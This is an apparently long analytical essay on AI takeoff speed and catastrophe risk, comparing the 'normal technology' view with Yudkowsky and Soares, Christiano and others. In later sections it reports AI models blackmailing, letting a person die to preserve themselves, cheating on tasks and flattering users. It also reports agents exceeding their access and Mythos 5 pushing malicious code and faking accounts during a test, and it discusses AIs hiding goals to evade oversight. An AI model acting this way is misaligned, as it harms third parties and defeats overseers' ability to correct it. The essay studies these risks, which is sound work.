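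Bottlenecks would still slow the rest of the economy. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition, and complains that people dismiss these obstacles with vague remarks about competitive pressure. The obstacles are a good objection to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one to the endpoint argument. That argument concerns what a superintelligence could do against people's wishes, and an AI trying to take over would not wait for organizations to approve its use.

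Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone could consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, because the two barely overlap. The safety argument depends on distinguishing capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people decide how much power a system gets, whereas capability is a property of the system itself.

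In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use Amodei's description of "powerful AI" as their example. The description begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then moves on to acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, all of which require somebody to give the AI access. Similarly, no AI can replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't allow. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, with regulation to back this up where necessary. They write that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

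*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people are not the smartest, but they hire smart people, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. The distinction between capability and power still holds, since a brilliant system on an isolated computer has less power than a mediocre one running a power station. But people fully decide how much power a system has only if it can't get more by itself, and getting around restrictions is a capability. The AI agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2026 went beyond what anyone intended, although the company noticed and paused some of its training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

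Companies also give AI power voluntarily. An agent that can edit files, spend money and run experiments is more useful than one that can only make suggestions, so the pressure to grant access will grow as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone doesn't determine the danger. But it is disputed whether people can limit the power of an AI that is much better than they are at finding loopholes. This is the same dispute as the one over MIRI's last premise, that humanity could not stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

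### Whether anyone would notice AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to explain what a real milestone looks like. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded. The effects were also immediate, since the bombs helped end a war within days and then changed relations between the great powers. They think AGI would differ on both counts.

To show why nobody would be sure AGI had arrived, they imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and run code. It would play chess better than any human by downloading a chess engine, and it might satisfy several definitions of AGI. But it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many ordinary jobs.

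Definitions based on AI's effects have a different problem. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like this definition because such systems would certainly matter, but they point out that it describes the state of the world, which nobody can test in a laboratory or confirm until AGI has spread through the economy. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

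Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that AGI is the decisive step, but they think that step comes later, when an AI first becomes able to defeat humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see no point at which humanity would suddenly lose control. If either pair is right, arguing about whether a given model is AGI is mostly a waste of time. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people need to recognize the later threshold, and nothing guarantees that it will be obvious when an AI crosses it.

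The nuclear comparison also leaves out secrecy. Few people outside the Manhattan Project knew the atomic bomb existed until the United States dropped it on Hiroshima. Company staff might similarly know about an AI breakthrough months before anyone else. This matters less if countries and companies quickly catch up with one another, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. A lead of that size matters little if AI's effects take decades, but it could matter a lot if AI research sped up sharply during those months.

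### How often technologies jump

The bomb was also unusual in how far it surpassed earlier explosives. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how unusual such jumps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

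AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years large, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. It examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused them all:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
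- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental missiles
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given amount of money could buy. Many important inventions produced no jump on the measures it checked. Penicillin caused no sudden break from the trend in American syphilis deaths, and computer chess improved without a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, caused no jump in image recognition.

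The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of one in any given decade is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1%.

Even this is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a broader list of 50 technologies and estimated that about 4 of them, or 8%, would show a large, robust jump, but noted that this might still be too many. On the other hand, the long-run average understates how often jumps have occurred in the industrial era, because some of AI Impacts' trends cover thousands of years and nine of the ten events happened after 1850.

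Some of the jumps were also predictable. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but set no record for crossing the Atlantic because they couldn't fly that far. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, they made the crossing about four times faster than the fastest liner, and years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump over aeroplanes. Anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that jump, but not from the Atlantic record alone.

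An AI's ability to take over could appear suddenly even if every skill improves smoothly, because one missing skill can hold back many others. People who track the separate skills might still see it coming if they know which ones are needed. But nobody knows how good at those skills an AI would have to be, whereas aircraft designers knew how far a plane had to fly to cross the Atlantic.

### When the technology does its own research

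A base rate is a good starting point when nothing else is known about a technology, and it puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump. AI Impacts used it this way in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviews the reasons for expecting AI to be an exception and finds none convincing. One such reason is that developers could run huge numbers of copies of the first AGI, but they could also do that with the slightly worse system before it.

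But the rate is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because that wouldn't have to be a discontinuity. AI Impacts notes that each step would be only a little faster than the one before. The AI Futures Project likewise says that the curves in its own forecasts become extremely steep without any sudden jumps.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which also makes them nearly impossible to find in a trend that is already so fast. METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a ten-year discontinuity, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would require the horizon to become ten billion times longer at once. If it went from 27 hours to a working year overnight, that would be less than two years of progress and wouldn't count. Davidson and Houlden's forecast gave only about a 20% chance of AI software making more than ten years of progress in one year,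 which would barely meet the ten-year minimum. The rarity of century-sized jumps should therefore give almost no reassurance to someone worried about three years of AI progress arriving in a few months.

A better historical question is how often a technology that helps to improve itself keeps accelerating. According to AI Impacts, such feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. The history of ship sizes shows why extrapolating them is risky. The Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that, if extended, reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The growth model for AI software also reaches infinity at a finite date when *r* is above 1. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared shortly before the late 1860s. It lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about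 forty years.

However, earlier technologies only helped people do research. People were always still needed, and their number grew slowly. Accelerating trends have usually run into some limit, but we can't infer from past cases where the limit is for a technology that supplies its own researchers, because no such technology has existed. AI Impacts said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case for an exception. Such models now exist, but their results depend on the value of *r*, which nobody has measured well.

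### What would count against the normal view

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are most likely to be wrong about recursive improvement. They doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie partly outside the technology. But in *AGI is not a milestone* they accept that it could speed up AI progress without limit, and could have some sudden effects even if wide diffusion stayed slow. Although they reject AGI as a milestone, they do believe in others. They want early-warning systems for recursive improvement, and they planned to turn their own testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

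*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by writers from both sides, including three from *AI 2027*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, it won't be a normal technology. They call alignment unsolved, oppose giving current AI control over critical systems, and warn that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic.

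Researchers still disagree about whether a company can build strong AGI in its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, as self-driving cars did. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions and collect better data, but safety limited the pace, and the process took two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving cars took so long because AI needed far more data than a person does, which better methods could fix. The example of driving doesn't settle the disagreement, because teenagers already have many years of experience of the physical world when they start learning.

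Some of the joint statement's predictions can already be checked. It said AI might reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on that test in November 2026, though with a setup adapted for it. The statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. If mathematics counts as science, both camps were wrong within a year. That doesn't show which camp is right about the longer term, but it suggests that neither should be trusted much on what AI won't be able to do by a given date.

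Narayanan and Kapoor have made riskier predictions of their own. They say AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks, unlike in chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* questions this because people have underestimated such limits before. Human accuracy at predicting protein shapes levelled off at about 40%, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached about 90%.

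METR's November 2026 results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since models still did badly at designing new tests of AI and judging philosophical arguments. If models improved rapidly at such work without years of real-world practice, that would be much stronger evidence against their view than another solved mathematics problem.

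## Whether the order of capabilities changes the danger

If a shortage of chips, slow laboratory work or slow adoption holds AI back, the world may spend years with AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this slower path would very likely end in catastrophe. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page of their online supplement, they write that their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". For all they know, AI could become dangerous in six months, or the field could stall for six years until someone has a critical insight, which takes another six years to mature. Either way, they expect AIs to gain more and more power until some group of them could take the planet's resources. They think things go well after that only if some of those AIs care deeply about people.

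Whether any superintelligent AIs care about people will depend on what developers have learned by then, which depends on the steps leading up to them. Developers might learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, or AI might help solve alignment before it becomes dangerous. Other disasters could come first, and people could lose control of the world without anyone building a superintelligence.

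### Learning from weaker systems

Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing a version, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in the next one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI developers can do the same. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They point to the wide range between a powerless agent and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this range, and people to notice and correct problems on the way.

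They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter. After many generations the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have had a chance to spot problems and adjust in each earlier generation. This case is easier than AI in one important way, because the enhanced humans would start with human minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy about enslaving dragons to argue that slow progress would do little to help. They say it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you" (quoted by Barnett and colleagues). Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

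A tiger that people have raised from birth can still kill its keeper. Dogs descend from wolves, but people changed their temperament by choosing which animals to breed. AI development looks more like breeding than like raising a single animal, because companies keep replacing their models with new ones. But breeders could only select for behaviour they saw, so breeding would have worked much less well if dangerous wolves had been able to act tame until they were strong enough to attack.

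Barnett and colleagues' evidence from AI itself is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw problems and patched them, without discovering a general solution to alignment. This is good evidence that iteration works on failures that developers can see and survive. It is weaker evidence about models' goals, because a more capable model also interprets instructions better, and so would follow them better even if nobody had changed its goals.

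Iteration also takes time. At the current pace, the length of task that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If developers need a year to trace a problem and test a fix, they will be applying the fix to models that can complete tasks about ten times as long as the original models could. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be only about 3.3 times as long. Barak, in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumed roughly fourfold growth a year. He expected AI to match a top computer security expert, then a top hacking team, then the best government hackers, all judged by the standards of 2025, with noticeable gaps between these steps. Those gaps still exist at the faster pace, but they give people less time to fix problems.

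Slower progress could also bring many more people into safety work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that if AI changed the world visibly before it became superintelligent, safety work might get as much support as work on climate change, or more. The amount of safety work could then grow perhaps hundreds of times larger. Researchers could also do more of it in sequence, which helps when one result depends on another.

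However, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that if society changes a lot during a slow takeoff, it becomes harder to predict the conditions in which later researchers will work. The post still concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, but doesn't find it unambiguously safer.

People also have to act on what they learn. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to see the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible. The submersible imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board, after years of warnings from engineers. OceanGate could have stopped diving and used a conventional hull. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a worse position, because there may be no known way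 to fix the cause of a warning sign.

### Whether AI can do safety research in time

AI might find the fixes for alignment itself. Barak says Yudkowsky and Soares consider only two cases, one where an AI is too weak to help more than a little with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and one where it is already too smart to trust. Relying on AI for this work requires a period in between, when AI is good enough to make real progress on alignment and people can still check or contain it.

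AI will speed up the rest of AI research too, so speeding up alignment research isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace alignment needs 30 more years of work and dangerous AI is ten years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment will take six years and dangerous AI will still arrive first, in two. For alignment to be solved first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as the research that makes AI more capable. If MIRI is right that alignment could take several generations of researchers, alignment research would need an even bigger advantage.

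At first, AI should be most useful on alignment problems with a clear measure of success. If researchers can measure how often a small model deceives its users, for example, AI agents can try many fixes and keep whichever scores best. But a fix that scores well might only have taught the model to deceive in ways the measurement misses. People can investigate whether this happened in a small model, but that would be much harder with a model that is better than its examiners at finding loopholes.

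Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and they can't settle that with a simple score. Designing new tests of AI and evaluating philosophical arguments seem to need similar judgement, and models still did badly at both in METR's November results.

If that weakness lasts, the order will be unfavourable. Research on capabilities is easier to automate where a benchmark gives a clear score, and most of the hardest questions in alignment have no such score. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research for some time before it speeds up alignment research. AI also already has some dangerous skills, such as finding large numbers of security flaws in widely used software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the flaws first, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two alignment proposals.

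AI doesn't have to solve alignment completely to be useful. Control research looks for ways to stop an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong, for example by having other AIs check its work. In a discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one of its defenders agreed that gradual progress makes control research more likely to work, but worried that the process might still be too fast and sloppy to save anyone.

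### Dangers and decisions that come early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them. They therefore reject the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity loses control for good if developers fail at alignment, but if they succeed, the aligned AI can solve the remaining problems.

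They list several such challenges, including new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and the seizure of power by whoever controls the most advanced AI. None of these requires an AI with goals of its own. A government or company could use a perfectly obedient system to take over a country. If this happened before superintelligence was built, it would also affect who later chose its goals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a course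 chosen in only 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

AI wouldn't speed everything up equally, so it could change the order of events as well as their pace. People wouldn't think any faster, and elections and courts would keep their schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. A threat that someone can design on a computer could therefore arrive well before a defence that doctors have to test on patients.

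Whether a problem can wait for a later, aligned AI depends on when people have to act. If the problem comes up late and nothing done earlier rules out a good solution, an aligned superintelligence will probably handle it better than people can today. But if a new weapon arrives before superintelligence, the response can't wait. Some decisions have to be made early even if the problem comes up late. Early rules on the rights of digital beings or the ownership of resources in space could set precedents that are hard to undo, and slow institutions need years to prepare.

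An agreement to share power is a clear case. Before anyone knows which country or company will lead, each has a reason to support a fair division, because it might be among the losers. Once one of them is far ahead, it has much less reason to agree. A superintelligence might write a better agreement, but by then the leader may be unwilling to sign it.

People can also influence how early helpful AI tools arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools that improve collective decisions, and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using advanced AI. Governments will be in a better position if they have good AI advisers before the worst dangers appear.

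How much the order matters depends partly on premises about alignment. Someone who is certain that any superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to care how people divide up the resources of other planets. But even Yudkowsky and Soares need some early decisions to go well, because the solution they propose is an international treaty. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because coordination is particularly easy while there are only a handful of leading AI companies, though it says that having both more time before takeoff and a slow takeoff would be better still. If stopping or slowing down gets harder as more companies catch up, the order of events matters even to people who care only about the endpoint.

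### Losing control without a superintelligence

An attack or a coup would be sudden, but people could also lose control gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that mistreats its population badly enough risks strikes, lost revenue or an army that refuses orders. If AI can do all of this work, those pressures weaken.

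People could become unable to change course without any AI planning a takeover, even if every AI did more or less what its owner asked. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a government might let AI write its regulations because officials can't keep up with change. Each step may be sensible by itself, but the changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can then speed up the replacement of workers.

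Iteration doesn't easily solve this problem, because developers fix the failures they can see, and here most steps look like successes.

The usual answer is that people would still have votes and property. If AI makes the economy much richer, even a small share of it could support everyone comfortably, and AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence. This is a serious reply, but it depends on institutions continuing to respect rights they no longer have any practical need to respect. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a civilisation of AIs would respect such rights. They point out that humans ignored the property rights of dodos and, until fairly recently, often ignored those of people from other cultures. But their example concerns AIs with their own goals, so it applies less directly to a society where humans still own obedient machines.

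*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* comes to a similar conclusion about a world that does reach superintelligence. It assumes that takeoff is smooth and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but that nobody has fully solved alignment or built extremely robust safeguards. Its guess is that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. Some of them might have moved their minds into computers, perhaps not entirely by choice. In this scenario, a smooth takeoff could spare humanity a sudden defeat and still end badly.

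There is little direct evidence of gradual disempowerment so far. Economic statistics show only small effects from AI, and people still set priorities even inside the AI companies. But the argument is about a time when AI can replace people in most roles. A long period just below superintelligence would give disempowerment more time to happen, so a slower path isn't automatically safer from this danger.

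### An illustration with three stages

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that building a superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. Now suppose that AI development passes through three stages first. Each stage has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the world survives the stage, people have a 30% chance of learning something that cuts the final risk from 50% to 10%. Further lessons don't reduce the risk any more.

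The world survives all three stages with probability 0.98³, or about 94.1%. The chance of learning nothing in any of them is 0.7³, or 34.3%. If lessons carry over to superintelligence, the average risk at the endpoint is

0.343 × 50% + 0.657 × 10% ≈ 23.7%,

and the total risk is

5.9% + 94.1% × 23.7% ≈ 28%.

If lessons don't carry over, the endpoint risk stays at 50%, and the stages only add danger.

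| Path | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| No earlier stages | 50% |
| Three stages, and lessons carry over | 28% |
| Three stages, and a lesson cuts the endpoint risk only to 30% | 41% |
| Three stages, and lessons don't carry over | 53% |

On these numbers, a 12% chance that lessons carry over is enough to offset the added danger of the path with stages. If lessons certainly carry over, the stages do more good than harm as long as each has less than about a 13% chance of catastrophe.

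The result is very different on a view closer to MIRI's. If the endpoint risk is 95% and a lesson cuts it only to 90%, three stages reduce the total from 95% to 92%. The path then hardly matters, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. They can accept that people learn things along the way and still reach that conclusion, as long as what people learn isn't nearly enough.

The example leaves out gradual disempowerment, which could make the stages more dangerous the longer they last. It also assumes that someone builds a superintelligence whatever happens. The stages would look better if an early failure persuaded governments to stop, and worse if an early success gave developers false confidence to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

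### Whether lessons carry over

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated what the years before superintelligence would look like, starting with Yudkowsky's response to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

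Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as quickly and have almost as much military value. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed enormously, when, in Christiano's words, "probably everyone is already freaking out". If this is right, many of the lessons about alignment would come from systems close to the dangerous ones, working on similar tasks with similar power. This fits Christiano's view that people can learn a great deal about alignment before the first critical try.

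Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier systems but denies that they will have nearly the same effects. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, there was a nearly self-sustaining reactor, but it was useless as a power source. He also estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but have had less than 10% of the human impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't optimizing chimpanzees to be useful, whereas AI developers are trying to make every model useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that this explains why AI might be different but doesn't show that it will be.

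Economic growth is only a rough guide to how much people will learn about making AI safe. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone died, partly because regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy. Even if growth stayed at that rate, researchers could learn a lot from systems inside laboratories. Output could instead double in four years without anyone finding out how to make a superintelligence safe. AI's small economic effects so far are therefore poor evidence about whether lessons carry over to a superintelligence.

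Yudkowsky argues that before an AI can hide everything it does from its operators, there will be an AI that can hide 95% of it, perhaps only two hours earlier. This earlier AI is almost as capable, but it has a strong reason to do nothing because it would probably be caught. An even weaker AI might partly understand its situation and avoid anything its operators would object to. Yudkowsky expects most operators to be pleased with how well it behaves. If they are alarmed instead, he thinks "they will not be able to align it", and someone else will go ahead even if they hold back.

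On this account, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in behaviour, so developers could collect years of reassuring results that wouldn't apply to the next model. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would react well to visible trouble. Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

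Barak finds such well-timed deception unlikely. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak imagines AIs moving up from the work of an intern to that of a senior employee, and then to running whole towns. For people to see nothing wrong, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks people are more likely to see many failures of growing size, though they might explain these away and so waste many chances to respond.

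The number of copies in use strengthens this argument. Suppose a model gives itself away in one conversation in a million. Over ten million conversations, the chance that it never does is about one in 22,000. But this assumes the conversations are independent, and they may not be, because copies of the same model may recognise the same opportunities and traps. Someone also has to notice the slip and understand what it means.

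Whether an AI waits also depends on whether later AIs would share its goals. One commenter noted that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a more capable system to replace it. The attempt would probably give people a clear warning. If successive models shared goals, though, a weaker one could leave the takeover to a stronger one. Barak considers this unlikely, since a model would have to care about its successors' success and not want anything badly enough to act sooner.

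Lessons from current systems would also be less useful if superintelligence came from a different kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models may lack a simple core of intelligence that nobody has yet discovered. If superintelligence took very little further research after that discovery, developers might never deploy a weaker version they could learn from. Barak accepts that a completely new approach would weaken the case for learning from current systems, but says it should also make people expect superintelligence later and worry less about today's models.

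Another commenter in the same discussion described the problem with two levels of capability. Above level X, AIs with the wrong goals can reliably hide them, and above level Y, AIs can take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can catch and study only AIs below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they catch may also be unrepresentative of those that can hide their goals. If Y is below X, AIs will still be making visible mistakes when they become able to take over, so researchers will learn from systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

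Yudkowsky's case against learning from weaker systems therefore depends on which AI can do first, hide bad goals or win against humans. That order isn't entirely fixed. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings, good behaviour would no longer be enough to hide bad ones, so a model would have to be more capable to hide them. Until researchers can do this, a model that passes every test might have good goals, or it might already be capable enough to hide bad ones.

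## What the behaviour of existing systems reveals about later ones

If a model with bad goals can pass every test, it is unclear what evidence could count against the pessimistic view. Barnett and colleagues think none could, and they consider this the biggest problem with Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They want a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that has passed tests on existing systems. They don't ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, which nobody could provide. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about superintelligence.

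Barnett made a similar complaint in the 2024 exchange about predicting endpoints. The later essay adds that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies could make them friendly, yet always found afterwards that the new evidence fitted their theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

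Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because the chatbot's makers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". Many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely while it is weak, so weak systems would mostly behave well whether or not a superintelligence would.

### How much good behaviour should change anyone's mind

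Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *H* be the pessimistic theory, that present training methods produce goals that would turn a superintelligence against people, and let *E* be something observed. Then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

Suppose someone starts at even odds, and that good behaviour by weak models has a probability of 0.95 on the optimistic theory and 0.9 on the pessimistic one. These numbers are invented. After seeing good behaviour, the person should believe the pessimistic theory with probability

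(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 49%.

After we see bad behaviour, the figure is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or about 67%. The table shows how these results depend on what the pessimistic theory predicted.

| Probability of good behaviour on the pessimistic theory | Belief after good behaviour | Belief after bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 91% |

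Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is therefore logically sound, because good behaviour hardly counts against their theory if the theory always made it likely. But a theory's row in the table depends on what it predicted before anyone saw the result. If theirs implied that companies would struggle to make weak models friendly, it belongs in the bottom row and should have lost a good deal of support. The dispute over what each theory predicted is hard to settle now because few people wrote down probabilities beforehand.

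Optimists have the same difficulty, because their most important prediction is also about a system that doesn't exist. They believe that friendliness learned in training will survive in a superintelligence.

Small changes can add up. With the numbers in the middle row, 20 independent observations of good behaviour would lower belief from 50% to about 25%, and 13 would roughly cancel one observation of bad behaviour. But a million polite conversations with one model are not a million independent observations, because they all result from the same training.

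Barnett and colleagues object that the argument about friendly chatbots would justify suspecting anyone, such as a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office and might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. But the cookies are no evidence either way, since a poisoner would bring them too. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences, so the analogy works only for someone who already thinks bad goals are rare, and Yudkowsky and Soares start from the opposite assumption.

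The OceanGate submersible shows how reassuring results can mislead people who don't understand what they are testing. According to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement, passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, and the hull's sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. The next few deep dives went fine, but the hull imploded in June 2023. Even a hull close to failure could have survived those earlier dives, but they looked like evidence of safety to anyone without a good theory of carbon-fibre hulls.

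### Whether past misbehaviour supports the pessimists

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, models that cheated on programming tasks, and chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

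Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so a theory of "human drives" fits the list better. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI, as it is in people.

An AI trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its goals were, so the resemblance is weak evidence about those goals. It also isn't obviously reassuring if a system far more capable than people has inherited the human tendency to cheat.

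The fact that models sometimes misbehave no longer favours either theory, because any sensible optimist expects it. The kind of misbehaviour, how often it occurs, and whether developers can get rid of it are more informative, and researchers studied all three in 2026.

### The July test and its replay

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting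 incident* (2026).

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm. According to The Record, the institute said its own choices had partly enabled the incident, but that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Willison put more of the responsibility on the testers, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

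At first AISI couldn't tell whether the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work, from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs the model carried on with its task while another AI made up realistic results for its actions. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the target.

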